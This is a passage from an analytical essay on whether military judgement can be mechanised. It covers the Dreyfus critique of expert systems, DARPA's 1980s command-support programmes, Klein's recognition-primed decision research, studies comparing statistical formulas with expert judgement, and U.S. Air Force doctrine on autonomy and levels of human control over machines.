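The evidence for the model is suggestive but rather thin. Dreyfus and Dreyfus worked from pilot interviews, flying manuals and other people's studies of chess and jazz. They defended this method by arguing that laboratory tasks remove the familiar context on which skill depends. They cited a study of judges who followed published guidelines on bail and sentencing in the laboratory, but in court relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers.

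They also used a well-known reasoning puzzle. Subjects see four cards showing A, D, 4 and 7, and must say which they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, and most people get it wrong. In a 1972 experiment, 24 people did an abstract version and a concrete one, in which they sorted envelopes and checked that every sealed letter had a fivepenny stamp. Seven solved the abstract version and 22 the concrete one, although the logic was the same. This is good evidence that people reason better about familiar things, but it does not test whether skill develops in five stages, or in that order.

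### How AI researchers replied

Alan Turing answered a version of the argument in 1950, before anyone had built an expert system. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, which people can know and choose to follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe what people's bodies do whether or not they know the laws. People plainly have no complete set of rules of conduct, but nobody can show by observation that they have no laws of behaviour, and a machine needs only these laws.

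Cognitive psychologists also argued that, with practice, people may come to apply a rule they once recited so quickly that they no longer notice it. An expert's feeling of intuition is therefore compatible with underlying rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus conceded that they had no argument in principle against this, but said there was "not a shred of experimental evidence" for it and found it more plausible that the brain stores whole examples. The Marine Corps states line 2 of the argument as a certainty, but the best-known defenders of that line judged it only to be more plausible than the alternative.

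Engineers mostly responded by improving the rules. Bruce Buchanan and Ted Shortliffe, who led the work on MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, saw that plain if-then rules do not distinguish between a definition, a cause, a rule of thumb and a coincidence. PROSPECTOR, a program for geologists, added a network of categories. If a geologist had reported pyrites, the program did not ask about sulphides, because the network listed pyrites as a sulphide. Later researchers turned to Bayesian networks, which represent how strongly one fact makes another probable. These additions made programs much more useful, but Fikes and Garvey, who write as insiders and admirers of the research, conclude that if-then rules could not replace a human expert's decisions.

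Chess, which the Dreyfus brothers had used as an example of intuitive skill, produced the most awkward evidence against their argument. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them with criteria that people had largely chosen by hand. Grandmasters don't play this way, so even if the Dreyfus model describes human experts perfectly, it doesn't settle whether a machine could do the same task by another method. Chess is an easy case in one way, though, because both players can see the whole board and the rules never change.

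### What the Pentagon built

DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and planned to spend $1 billion on machine intelligence over ten years. Expert systems were to provide the reasoning in three showpiece applications: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. The last two came closest to a commander's work. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is a history of the programme that DARPA commissioned but stopped supporting before it was finished.

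**Pilot's Associate** was meant to help a fighter pilot with nearly every decision in the cockpit. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes its purpose as improving the pilot's situational awareness by helping to manage information and control the aircraft. Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, divide it into an assessor that tracked the outside situation, another that tracked the state of the aircraft, a mission planner, a tactics planner and an interface. In 1986 DARPA gave Lockheed $13.2 million to build a version for air-to-air combat and McDonnell $8.8 million to build one for attacking ground targets. Both companies paid half the cost themselves because they hoped to win the contract for the next fighter.

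In a simulator in March 1988, Lockheed's version found and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. The system took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight. DARPA had expected this and was counting on faster computers, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, a later account that draws on Roland and Shiman.

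Speed did not end the project. Each expert system pursued its own objective, so the pilot sometimes received conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers responded with a "plan and goal graph", which linked the pilot's actions to the goals they might serve, so that the program could infer what the pilot was trying to do and fit its advice to that. This is Kant's regress as an engineering problem. Several sets of rules applied at once, and the engineers needed something beyond those rules to settle which should prevail, so they used the pilot's own purpose.

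The software also could not reliably recognise certain enemy manoeuvres or predict the positions of the two aircraft afterwards. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach a cockpit. In a passage that the Good Science Project quotes, Banks and Lizza, who had run the project for the Air Force, wrote that methods were missing for reasoning under uncertainty, modelling the pilot and verifying that a large body of rules was correct. They counted exposing those gaps as one of the programme's purposes, which is fair, although as its managers they had good reason to see it that way.

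Battle management did better, and the Navy kept the system built for its Pacific Fleet. The system was meant to help the staff at Pearl Harbor keep track of their own ships, draw inferences about enemy forces and compare plans. DARPA set up a test room near the operational headquarters and fed it the same live data, with safeguards to keep it from affecting real operations. Naval officers tried each prototype and told the builders what was wrong with it. The first of five planned expert systems arrived in June 1986 and was soon monitoring ships. The Good Science Project reports that by 1987 staff could do in as little as 90 minutes some tasks that had previously taken 15 hours.

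A companion system spent a six-month tour aboard a ship, even though it could not yet run in real time. Most of its university developers lacked security clearances and had to write much of it using invented data.

The Army's version was more ambitious. According to Roland and Shiman, it aimed to cut the time a corps staff needed to write a battle plan from three days to two hours. Small teams at Army posts collected the rules from officers, and an infantry division gave enthusiastic reviews to a prototype called ANALYST. Those reviews were not measurements, however, and the two hours was only a goal. The published figure for the naval system also measures time, not whether the plans were better or worse than those of an unaided staff.

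The programme's decline had more to do with a change of management than with philosophy. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, did not share Hubert Dreyfus's objections and thought AI possible in theory. But he believed that existing methods broke down as problems grew, and that money could not produce the missing ideas. He compared the effort to trying to row to the moon. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. An article in War on the Rocks gives the common verdict that the programme promised too much and delivered too little. That verdict seems right about the programme's ambition to build general machine intelligence, but too harsh about the system at Pearl Harbor.

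### DART and the plan somebody else wrote

The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) grew out of the same line of research. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States had to send a large army to Saudi Arabia, and a manager at the contractor BBN proposed an AI tool to help plan how to move troops and equipment from Europe.

*Using Spoken Language to Facilitate Military Transportation Planning* (Bates, Ellard and colleagues, 1991) describes how planners worked. They usually took a ready-made plan for a hypothetical operation and altered it to fit the crisis. The core of such a plan was a table of movements, which in BBN's development copy had about 9,000 entries for units and 20,000 for cargo. Each unit travelled from its base to a port of departure, then to a port of arrival, and on to its destination, with a date for each step. Planners edited the table on screen, changed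 the number of ships and aircraft available, and ran a simulation to check whether everything arrived on time. If it did not, they went back to the table.

DART therefore tested only whether a plan that people had written was feasible, which depends on capacities, distances and dates. The simulation did not need a theory of what the enemy intended, and when the ships ran short, a planner decided what to give up.

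Reports differ on how much time DART saved. Bates and colleagues, citing a personal communication, say the workstations cut routine analysis of a plan from three days to one. Fikes and Garvey, relying on DARPA, say that feasibility estimates which had taken four days were routinely ready within hours. Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, went further, saying that DART repaid DARPA's 30 years of investment in AI within a few months (cited in Hedberg, 2002). The claim rests on Reis's authority, and he was defending his agency's spending. Still, every account agrees that DART was much faster than the old method, and the military went on using it. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* describes another planning system from that war, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory helped build to schedule an airlift that averaged more than 100 missions a day.

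Later planning tools kept much the same division of labour, in which the program applied the rules and a human decided when to relax one. Planners using the Barrel Allocator, a scheduling program for Air Force transport aircraft, usually had more requests than aircraft, so no schedule could satisfy every constraint. A planner who knew that one constraint did not matter much that week could relax it, and the program would then find a solution. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that a newer airlift planning program, ARTIV, still calculates its basic network of planes, crews and routes by mathematical optimisation rather than machine learning. A separate part of the program uses game theory and intelligence data to predict what an adversary might do.

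One system of this kind did write battle plans. Ground, Kott and Budd (2002), in *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations*, say that CADET, a program they built, "compared favorably with human planners" in continuing experiments. The claim needs independent support, but it counts against the idea that rules are good only for timetables. In the staff process that CADET was meant to speed up, the commander first sketches several courses of action, and the staff then spends between two and eight hours working out tasks and timings. CADET took over the staff's step, after the commander had decided what to attempt.

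### Whether the argument reaches systems that learn

All these systems satisfied line 1 of the argument. A learned model contains no hand-written rules about war, so it satisfies line 1 only if "rules" covers any procedure a computer can carry out. Line 2 must then mean that no computation can do what judgement does. The three reasons for line 2 were about instructions that people write down, and not all of them hold for computation in general.

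Machine learning weakens the objection from tacit knowledge more than any other. A classifier's builders do not have to ask anyone how to recognise a helicopter. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go, after learning from records of human games and from playing against itself. Strong Go players often cannot explain why a move looks right, and AlphaGo did not need them to. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had suggested that the brain stores examples in a way that lets it recognise similar ones later. A learned model does roughly the same, so their theory of expertise gives little reason to think such a machine could not have expertise.

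But machine learning needs records, and no database records the kind of friendship that led Captain Takashima to believe an incredible report from a pilot he had known for years. Large wars are also few and unlike one another. A program can play Go against itself millions of times under the real rules, but a simulated war is only as good as the assumptions of the people who wrote it. Learning also worsens the verification problem that Banks and Lizza reported, because an engineer can read an expert system's rules one at a time but cannot do that with the numbers in a learned model.

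The regress is also much less of a problem for a learned model, which has no written definition of "helicopter" to interpret, only the effect of many labelled examples, and Kant thought that examples sharpen judgement. Wittgenstein's pupil is still a problem, because any finite set of examples fits more than one pattern. A model may have learned a different pattern from the one its trainers intended, without anybody noticing until it meets a case where the two patterns give different answers, as the pupil did after 1,000.

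The Dreyfus brothers raised this objection to neural networks in the early 1990s, with a story about an army program that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Nobody has found a record of that experiment, and it may be a legend. In a documented case from 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that a model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had also learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, and used this as a clue because some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others. It generally did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data. People also generalise wrongly, but they have similar bodies and upbringings, so other people can anticipate their mistakes more easily.

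The frame problem is different for a language model, because nobody gives the model a list of what is relevant. For each piece of text it processes, the model calculates how much weight to give to the earlier pieces, using numbers it acquired in training. This gives a usable but fallible answer to the question of relevance. Trials can show how often that answer is right about military situations, whereas a list of everything relevant could not be tested because nobody could finish writing it. The model is also limited to its training and what people or sensors feed it. Like the battalion commander, it will not allow for thorns that are missing from the map.

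None of the three reasons supports line 2 in its wide sense. The best-known argument that might support it comes from John Lucas and later Roger Penrose, who built on Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof. That argument is about mathematical truth, and few logicians accept it. The Marine Corps had good reason in 1996 to doubt that officers could write their judgement down for a machine to follow, but its reasons do not settle whether a machine could acquire judgement from examples, as officers partly do.

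## Judgement as trained intuition, and when it can be trusted

The Marine Corps also explains how a commander with good judgement decides, which arguments about rules do not. It holds that experienced people recognise a situation as one of a kind they know, and that a suitable action then comes to mind. By the time the Corps published MCDP 6, psychologists had studied this skill for decades, at first in chess masters, so the Corps had more evidence for this claim than for its statements about artificial intelligence. But the claim also makes those statements harder to defend, because machine learning is a way of recognising patterns from examples.

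### Comparing options and recognising situations

The U.S. Marine Corps describes two theories of how people make decisions. In the analytical theory, people generate several options, compare them all against a list of criteria and choose the one that scores best. This takes time, and in principle reasoning power matters more than experience. In the intuitive theory, an experienced commander concentrates on understanding the situation and then takes the first solution that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon named "satisficing" in the 1950s. If there is time, the commander checks the solution and, if it is flawed, moves on to the next reasonable one.

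The Corps wants intuition to be the norm because it is faster, which is an advantage in the OODA loop. The Corps also regards war as an art in which no problem has a perfect answer, so a staff that keeps looking for the best option is wasting time. And it trusts experienced Marines to find a workable option on the first try.

The Corps still recommends analysis for planning before hostilities, choosing equipment, calculating supply rates, and making decisions that somebody will later have to justify. It adds that analysis may help commanders who are inexperienced or who face a problem they have never met before. This last exception is awkward because the Corps also says that every situation in war is unique. If every battle were wholly new, commanders could not use past experience to recognise what was happening. The theory of trained intuition works only if battles are similar in ways that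 an experienced person notices, but too different for a checklist to work.

Soldiers had a name for this skill long before psychologists studied it. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the French phrase *coup d'oeil*, literally a stroke of the eye, for the ability to grasp a confused situation at once. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) quotes his definition of it as "the rapid discovery of a truth" that an ordinary mind would miss or would reach only after long reflection. The Marine Corps gives coup d'oeil as an example of understanding, the top level of its information hierarchy, and attributes it to "gifted commanders". Yet it also wants training to develop pattern recognition in its leaders, which would be pointless if the gift were entirely inborn. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat read Clausewitz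 as accepting some natural talent but expecting officers to develop the skill through education, experience and practice. They fear that officers who defer to AI will get less of that practice.

### How recognition produces a decision

Clausewitz described the skill without explaining how it works. The Corps took its explanation mainly from Gary Klein, an American psychologist whose company studied fire commanders for the US Army. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years in the fire service. Each officer recounted an incident that had tested him. The interviewers then went back over it on a timeline to find decision points, moments when somebody could have done something different.

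The researchers found that officers under pressure rarely compared options. They had expected the officers to compare only two instead of a full list, and had thought even that a radical hypothesis. Klein (1989), in *Strategies of Decision Making*, recalls a commander who said that he never made decisions.

Klein and his colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. In its 1989 form it runs as follows:

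1. The commander recognises the situation as typical of a familiar kind. If it is unfamiliar, the commander looks for more information.
2. With recognition come four things: goals that are feasible, cues worth watching, expectations about what will happen next, and a typical action.
3. If events contradict the expectations, the commander reconsiders what kind of situation this is.
4. The commander imagines carrying out the typical action in this particular place, looking for anything that could go wrong.
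5. If the action seems likely to work, the commander orders it. If it nearly works, the commander changes it. If it fails, the commander imagines the next most typical action.

Step 3 may explain what people call a sixth sense. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire at the back of the house. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. Klein and colleagues suggest that he had noticed a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

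A rescue from a highway overpass shows steps 4 and 5. A woman who had jumped was hanging, barely conscious, on the metal supports of a road sign, where two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew, while fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. He then thought of a rescue strap, which had the same problem, and of other ways to use the strap, which were too complicated to talk his crew through. Finally he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which fastens from behind with one buckle, and he ordered his crew to use it. He considered the methods one at a time, without comparing them, and decided in less than a minute.

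The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He had not thought of a rope because fire services no longer regarded ropes as a main rescue tool.

Staffs can plan in much the same way. Klein watched an Army brigade staff whose operations officer wanted to delay an enemy by blowing a crater in a forest road, laying mines beside it and shelling the vehicles as they stopped. Somebody objected that no observer could direct the artillery there. Somebody else proposed scatterable mines, but these do not work among trees. The officer gave up the site only after these problems emerged, and chose open ground without anyone listing and scoring all the possible sites. Klein (2008) wrote that other researchers, working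 separately, had reached similar conclusions about how people decide. This line of research included studies of Navy commanders, jurors and nuclear power plant operators.

The Army had paid for the firefighter research partly to learn how to build computer aids for command staffs. Klein and colleagues advised the Army to build aids that help people see the situation. They suspected that under time pressure people would ignore software that offered a set of options, or perform worse with it.

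### Where the 87 per cent came from

In an end note to MCDP 6, the Marine Corps supports its preference for intuition by citing Klein's estimate that decision-makers use intuitive methods 87 per cent of the time and analytical methods 13 per cent. It adds that his study was biased in favour of analysis, and that newer research, including work on warship control rooms and airline cockpits, puts the split nearer 95 to 5.

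The first estimate very probably comes from the interviews with fire commanders, although the Corps says it covers a variety of disciplines. The interviews produced 156 decision points, and at 127 of them (81 per cent) the officer had matched the situation to something familiar. Leaving out one fire, at an oil pumping station, raises the share to exactly the figure the Corps cites.

| Decisions | Share made by recognition | Source |
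|---|---|---|
| Fire commanders, without the pumping station | 117 of 134 (87%) | Klein and colleagues |
| Fire commanders at the pumping station | 10 of 22 (45%) | Klein and colleagues |
| Army brigade staff in a five-hour exercise | 26 of 27 (96%) | Klein |
| Experienced people, non-routine incidents only | about 50 to 80% | Klein |
| Experienced people, routine decisions included | more than 90% | Klein |
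| Novices | as low as 40% | Klein |

Of the incidents in the firefighter study, the pumping station fire most resembled a military campaign. In midwinter an oil tank ruptured and caught fire, with flames more than 50 feet high. Companies from six small towns arrived to find no water on the site, very little foam and no agreed commander. None of them had seen anything like it. They struggled for two days, spent the third planning, and contained the fire after a week, largely because they had called in consultants who knew fires of that size. One officer said that until then "our heads were like stone". Klein and colleagues reasonably counted this fire separately, because the officers were not experts in fires of that kind. But military doctrine has to cover such cases, because a commander in war is quite likely to face something outside their experience.

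The percentages also depend on a broad definition of intuition. Under the model, somebody who thinks hard about one option after another, as at the overpass, is still using recognition. The interviewers often had to suggest the alternatives themselves, sometimes by asking what a foolish novice might have done. The interviews relied on memories, a few more than five years old, and the researchers did not formally test whether two people would classify the same answer alike. They acknowledged these limits and did not offer the interviews as firm evidence for their model.

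The larger problem is that the percentages measure how often people decide by recognition, not how well. Klein and colleagues state that they were studying how the decisions were made, not whether they were correct, and they noticed errors of judgement in some incidents. Most private investors probably buy shares without a formal comparison too, but that does not show that they choose well. The Marine Corps attached the percentages to its claim that intuition is "more appropriate" for most decisions in war, but the percentages do not support that claim.

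### Formulas that beat experts

Other researchers had measured how often experts were right, and their results were much less favourable to experts. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which professionals and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as which students would do well or which parolees would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well as the professionals in nearly every study.

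Such a formula can be very crude. In 1965 Lewis Goldberg compared 29 psychologists and trainees with a rule for deciding, from a personality questionnaire, whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic. The rule added three of the patient's scores, subtracted two others and checked whether the result reached 45. Across 861 patients, the clinicians averaged 62 per cent correct, the best of them got 67 per cent, and the rule got 70 per cent.

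In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published the largest comparison of formulas with expert judgement, a meta-analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in only 6 to 16 per cent, while the rest were roughly level. Experts with more experience did no better against the formulas. Formulas do well partly because, unlike people, they always produce the same prediction from the same facts.

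Klein had rejected earlier psychological research on bias in human judgement because most of it came from artificial laboratory tasks. That objection does not apply to Meehl and Grove, whose evidence came largely from real patients, students and offenders.

A better defence is that commanders do more than predict. A formula needs a fixed question, the same few facts about each case and enough past cases with known results. A staff officer estimating whether a bridge will hold or a convoy will be late may have all of these, but the commander at the overpass had none, and a formula could not have produced a new use for a ladder belt. Meehl described an exception even for predictions, now known as the broken-leg case. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should overrule it. Captain Takashima had this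 kind of information when he learned of an armoured column on ground marked impassable. Meehl warned that people think they have found such exceptions far too often, and lose accuracy by overruling the formula when they should leave it alone.

### What makes intuition reliable

In 2009 Klein wrote a paper with Daniel Kahneman, a founder of the research on bias. Kahneman's doubts about expert confidence went back to the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He and his colleagues watched groups of recruits try to get a log over a wall, and felt sure they could see who would lead well. Reports from the officer school later showed that their predictions were little better than guesses, yet they felt just as sure about the next group.

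The two men expected to disagree but found that they had been studying different kinds of expert. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must provide cues that reliably indicate what will happen next, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders and intensive-care nurses often meet both conditions, while people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts do not. People feel confident whether or not the conditions hold, so confidence does not show that an intuition can be trusted.

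Kahneman and Klein thought that intuition can be useful even under uncertainty. They compared war with poker, where good play improves the odds even though any single hand may lose. But war involves many different tasks, and how well these meet their conditions for trusting intuition depends on the level of war.

A squad works largely with physical cues. Thorns stop infantry and mud bogs down vehicles in every war, and a squad leader usually learns within minutes whether a choice was a good one. But real fights are rare, and the worst mistakes kill the people who might have learned from them. Most practice therefore comes from exercises, in which the opponents tend to be other Marines who think the same way. A sergeant's intuition about ground or a tired squad probably deserves a good deal of trust, but less when it concerns an enemy the sergeant has never fought.

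Air combat comes closest to meeting both conditions, at least in the cockpit. Physics limits what an aircraft can do, and crews on an instrumented range can review every move the same day. The US Navy opened its Topgun school in 1969, where pilots fought instructors who flew like the enemy. Navy crews over Vietnam had been shooting down a little over two aircraft for each one they lost in air combat, and in the later years of the war they shot down about twelve. The Air Force had not yet made a similar change to its training, and its results did not improve. There were few fights and other things changed as well, but this is decent evidence that practice with accurate feedback improves fast judgement.

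The control room is a harder case for trained intuition. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. A psychologist testified that the crew had seen what they expected to see. Klein objected that if they had missed a real F-14, experts could have blamed them for ignoring what they had reason to expect. He thought the crew couldn't get the cues they needed from inside the control room. Either way, hardly any crew had had the chance to learn from experience how an airliner and a real attacker differ on a screen.

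A campaign meets neither condition well. A general may command only one in a career. Results take months or years and also depend on luck, politics and the enemy's mistakes, so nobody can be sure which decision mattered. The nearest evidence is Philip Tetlock's study of 284 political and economic experts over nearly two decades, published in 2005. Their long-range forecasts were little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules.

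The Marine Corps nevertheless recommends intuition for most "tactical or operational" decisions. The operational level covers campaigns, and there the doctrine goes well beyond the evidence. A formula fitted to past campaigns would not help much either, because there have been too few. Klein himself lists ample time, conflicting interests and the need to justify a decision as reasons to compare options, and these seem to fit a general's work better. He also concedes that recognition is a weak way to prepare for the worst an opponent might do.

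### Pattern recognition in people and machines

The U.S. Marine Corps defines judgement as a skill "based on experience and intuition", and intuition as pattern recognition "based on experience and judgment". The definitions are circular, with experience as their only independent basis. A machine-learning engineer would describe a trained classifier in similar terms, with examples in place of experience.

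The resemblance goes beyond recognition. In the Go program AlphaGo, a network suggested a few plausible moves, and a search then explored what might follow from each. The commander who thought of a harness and then imagined turning the woman over did something similar. If Klein described judgement correctly, something other than pattern recognition must distinguish a Marine from a machine. Three differences seem plausible.

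People may still learn from fewer examples than machines do, but this difference is one of degree and has been narrowing, so it is a poor basis for calling judgement "purely human". AlphaGo's first network trained on about 30 million board positions, far more than any player sees in a lifetime. But Klein's fire commanders had been to hundreds of house fires, and they were novices again at their first burning oil tank. They also began their careers with some twenty years' experience of heat, buildings and frightened people. A language model gets a partial substitute for that background from its training text, and since 2020 these models have been able to pick up some new tasks from a few examples in their instructions.

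*People cope better than machines with an enemy who adapts.* An enemy can learn which cues the other side trusts and then fake them. This works very well on people. In 1973 Egypt repeatedly held exercises near the Suez Canal, and when it massed troops there in October, Israeli intelligence took the build-up for another exercise. It also works on machines. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to play against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program played badly enough by ordinary standards that amateurs could beat it easily, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by leading it into a kind of position that it misjudged. A person who had lost that way twice would have become suspicious. KataGo's internal numbers were fixed, so it kept losing until its developers retrained it, and researchers then found ways to beat the retrained versions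 too. This is a serious reason to keep people involved against a clever opponent, but it depends on how engineers build and update programs, so it may not last.

*People know what the action is for.* Takashima could abandon his mission because he knew its aim. Somebody can tell a machine the aim too, and the engineers of the Pilot's Associate had already built a program that inferred a pilot's goals from his actions. Knowing the aim is harder when several aims conflict. During a gas leak, one of the fire commanders had to choose between breaking into an empty house that might catch fire and losing time looking for the owners or a key. He decided not to break in because he did not want the public to think of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". He could not have worked out from the gas or the house how much his department's reputation mattered against the risk of a fire. A program could make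 the same choice if somebody gave it a figure for that reputation, but whoever set the figure would already have done the hardest part of the judging.

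## Autonomy and levels of human judgement in Air Force doctrine

AFDN 25-1, the U.S. Air Force's 2025 note on AI, ties the amount of human judgement a decision needs to the harm a mistake would do. A commander may let a machine act more freely where its errors are tolerable, and should keep human judgement more closely involved where an error would be grave. The Marine Corps sorts work by the kind of thinking it takes, so the two services can disagree about the same task. The Air Force reached its rule after years of debate about how much freedom to give unmanned aircraft and its own officers.

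### How the Air Force adopted mission command

For decades the Air Force described its command of aircraft as "centralized control, decentralized execution". One senior airman decided where to send aircraft, and the crews decided how to fly their missions. The preference for central control owed much to North Africa in 1942 and 1943, where American ground commanders kept aircraft over their own troops and nobody could combine them for a larger attack. Aircraft are few and fast, so a commander who sees the whole theatre can send them where they matter most.

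Better communications made central control more tempting. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the air operations centre, the headquarters that directs a theatre's air campaign, combined information from satellite links, airborne command aircraft and surveillance feeds into a single picture. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025), theatre air commanders typically kept most of their authority for themselves, which left the force vulnerable to an enemy who could destroy or disrupt that headquarters.

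In 2021 the Air Force rewrote its capstone publication, AFDP 1, and adopted mission command. In *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower*, Mulgund says the old tenet evolved into "centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution". In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force rewrites basic doctrine, focuses on mission command, airpower evolution*, General Charles Brown, then Chief of Staff, tells leaders to push decisions to "the lowest competent, capable level".

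AFDP 3-0.1 explains the new wording. Erwin's *Air Force doctrine realigns to create a more lethal, resilient force* reports that the service released it with two other doctrine publications in January 2025. Command stays with a single airman. Under distributed control, this airman gives subordinate commanders the authority to plan, prepare, carry out and assess operations. Under decentralised execution, which is narrower, the officer who leads a large formation on a raid may change the squadrons' tasks to achieve what the air commander wants, but does not command them.

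The change has gone less far than the slogan suggests. In AFDP 3-0.1 the U.S. Air Force still calls central control through the air operations centre "the preferred C2 method" and reserves distributed control for certain conditions. *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (2026), a paper from the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, finds the new principles "under-realized in practice". It borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of coupling. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly forces changes in the others. The paper argues for tight coupling of information, so that everyone shares one picture, and loose coupling of decisions, so that subordinates can still judge for themselves within the commander's intent.

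The Air Force used "autonomy" to describe people before applying it to AI in the note. Its 2015 basic doctrine described command and control as a range "between direct control and total autonomy", where autonomy meant the freedom of subordinate commanders. The 2025 publication warns that subordinates may exceed their authority if given too little and may cause chaos if given too much.

It also criticises a habit from recent wars, in which superiors delegated through a kind of contract, "if this, then you can do that". These contracts have the same form as rules in an expert system. The Air Force wants its officers to have more latitude, but people usually delegate to weapons through this kind of contract. For example, an air defence system may fire if a detected object is above a certain speed and inside a certain area.

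### Plans for autonomous aircraft

The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) set out a path from remote control to what its planners called full autonomy. At the time, one operator controlled one aircraft and spent much of the work flying it to and from the target area. The planners first wanted one pilot and four sensor operators to handle up to four aircraft at once in quiet conditions. In the last stage, from fiscal year 2025 to 2047, swarms of aircraft would refuel in flight, repair themselves and engage targets automatically, with a few people directing them. The aircraft would get new tactics from programmers or from what other members of the swarm had learned.

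Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions* quotes a prediction that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring decisions, instead of "in the loop". The loop was Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act cycle. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the planners expected aircraft that could perceive and act with little human input to "greatly shorten decision time". The Marines' emphasis on speed had already created the same temptation to automate the human step.

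Under the plan, machines would make complex combat decisions only if law and policy allowed it, and people would keep the ability to change the level of autonomy to suit the mission or a phase of it. The 2009 plan therefore already included the central idea of the 2025 note, an adjustable amount of human judgement.

The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) superseded the plan. RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft, a name that again refers to a pilot. When the service released another plan, for small drones, in 2016, Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed its work on remotely piloted aircraft, still wanted one person "on the loop" supervising a fleet. But he told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Keeping the Human Involved*, that a human would decide on airstrikes.

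Mica Endsley, an Air Force chief scientist and psychologist known for her research on how pilots keep track of their surroundings, proposed "flexible autonomy" in the first *Autonomous Horizons* study (2015). Control of a task, a subsystem or a whole aircraft would pass back and forth between person and machine as circumstances changed. Returning control to a person can be difficult, because someone who has been watching a reliable machine may not know enough about the situation to take over.

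Her successor, Greg Zacharias, wrote the second study, *Autonomous Horizons: The Way Forward* (2019). His three broad goals for autonomous systems were proficiency, trustworthiness and flexibility. Flexibility included the ability to change roles, so a machine might be a person's subordinate in one task and a peer in another. Doctrine has been more cautious, and in AFDN 25-1 a machine acts within authority that people have delegated to it, so it is always a subordinate.

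### Degrees of human and machine control

AFDP 3-99 (2021), on the Air Force's part in joint operations across every domain from land to cyberspace, had an appendix that divided human and machine control into six degrees. The best-known scale of this kind is older and has ten. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published it in 1978, when they were studying undersea robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In simplified form it runs:

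1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if a person approves.
6. It allows a person a limited time to veto the recommendation, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
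10. It acts and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is a small engineering change with large consequences in a war. If the operator is too busy or confused to respond, or is dead, a level 6 machine goes ahead, whereas a level 5 machine stops.

A single level can't describe a whole aircraft, however. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A drone might search a valley by itself at level 10 but attack only at level 5. This fits the Marine hierarchy quite well, since the Corps also gives machines more freedom in handling data than in making decisions.

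AFDP 3-0.1 kept the earlier advice on human-machine teaming but left out the six degrees. It tells commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", especially over the use of force, but gives commanders no scale for choosing a level. It also tells them to train alongside their machines so that they learn when to trust them and when to be sceptical. By September 2026 the U.S. Air Force's doctrine library no longer listed AFDP 3-99.

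### Expert systems, automation and the loop

The U.S. Air Force's web page for AFDN 25-1 links to a podcast in which AI discusses the note. On 12 September 2026 the Air Force still listed no other doctrine note on AI, but the library's menu included a page on "AI & Automation" under a project called AFD35, which also deals with the future of doctrine.

The note describes expert systems as a complement to human experts, which agrees with MCDP 6 and with the record of the 1980s and 1990s. But the harder question in 2025 was what to do with machines that nobody had programmed with an expert's rules.

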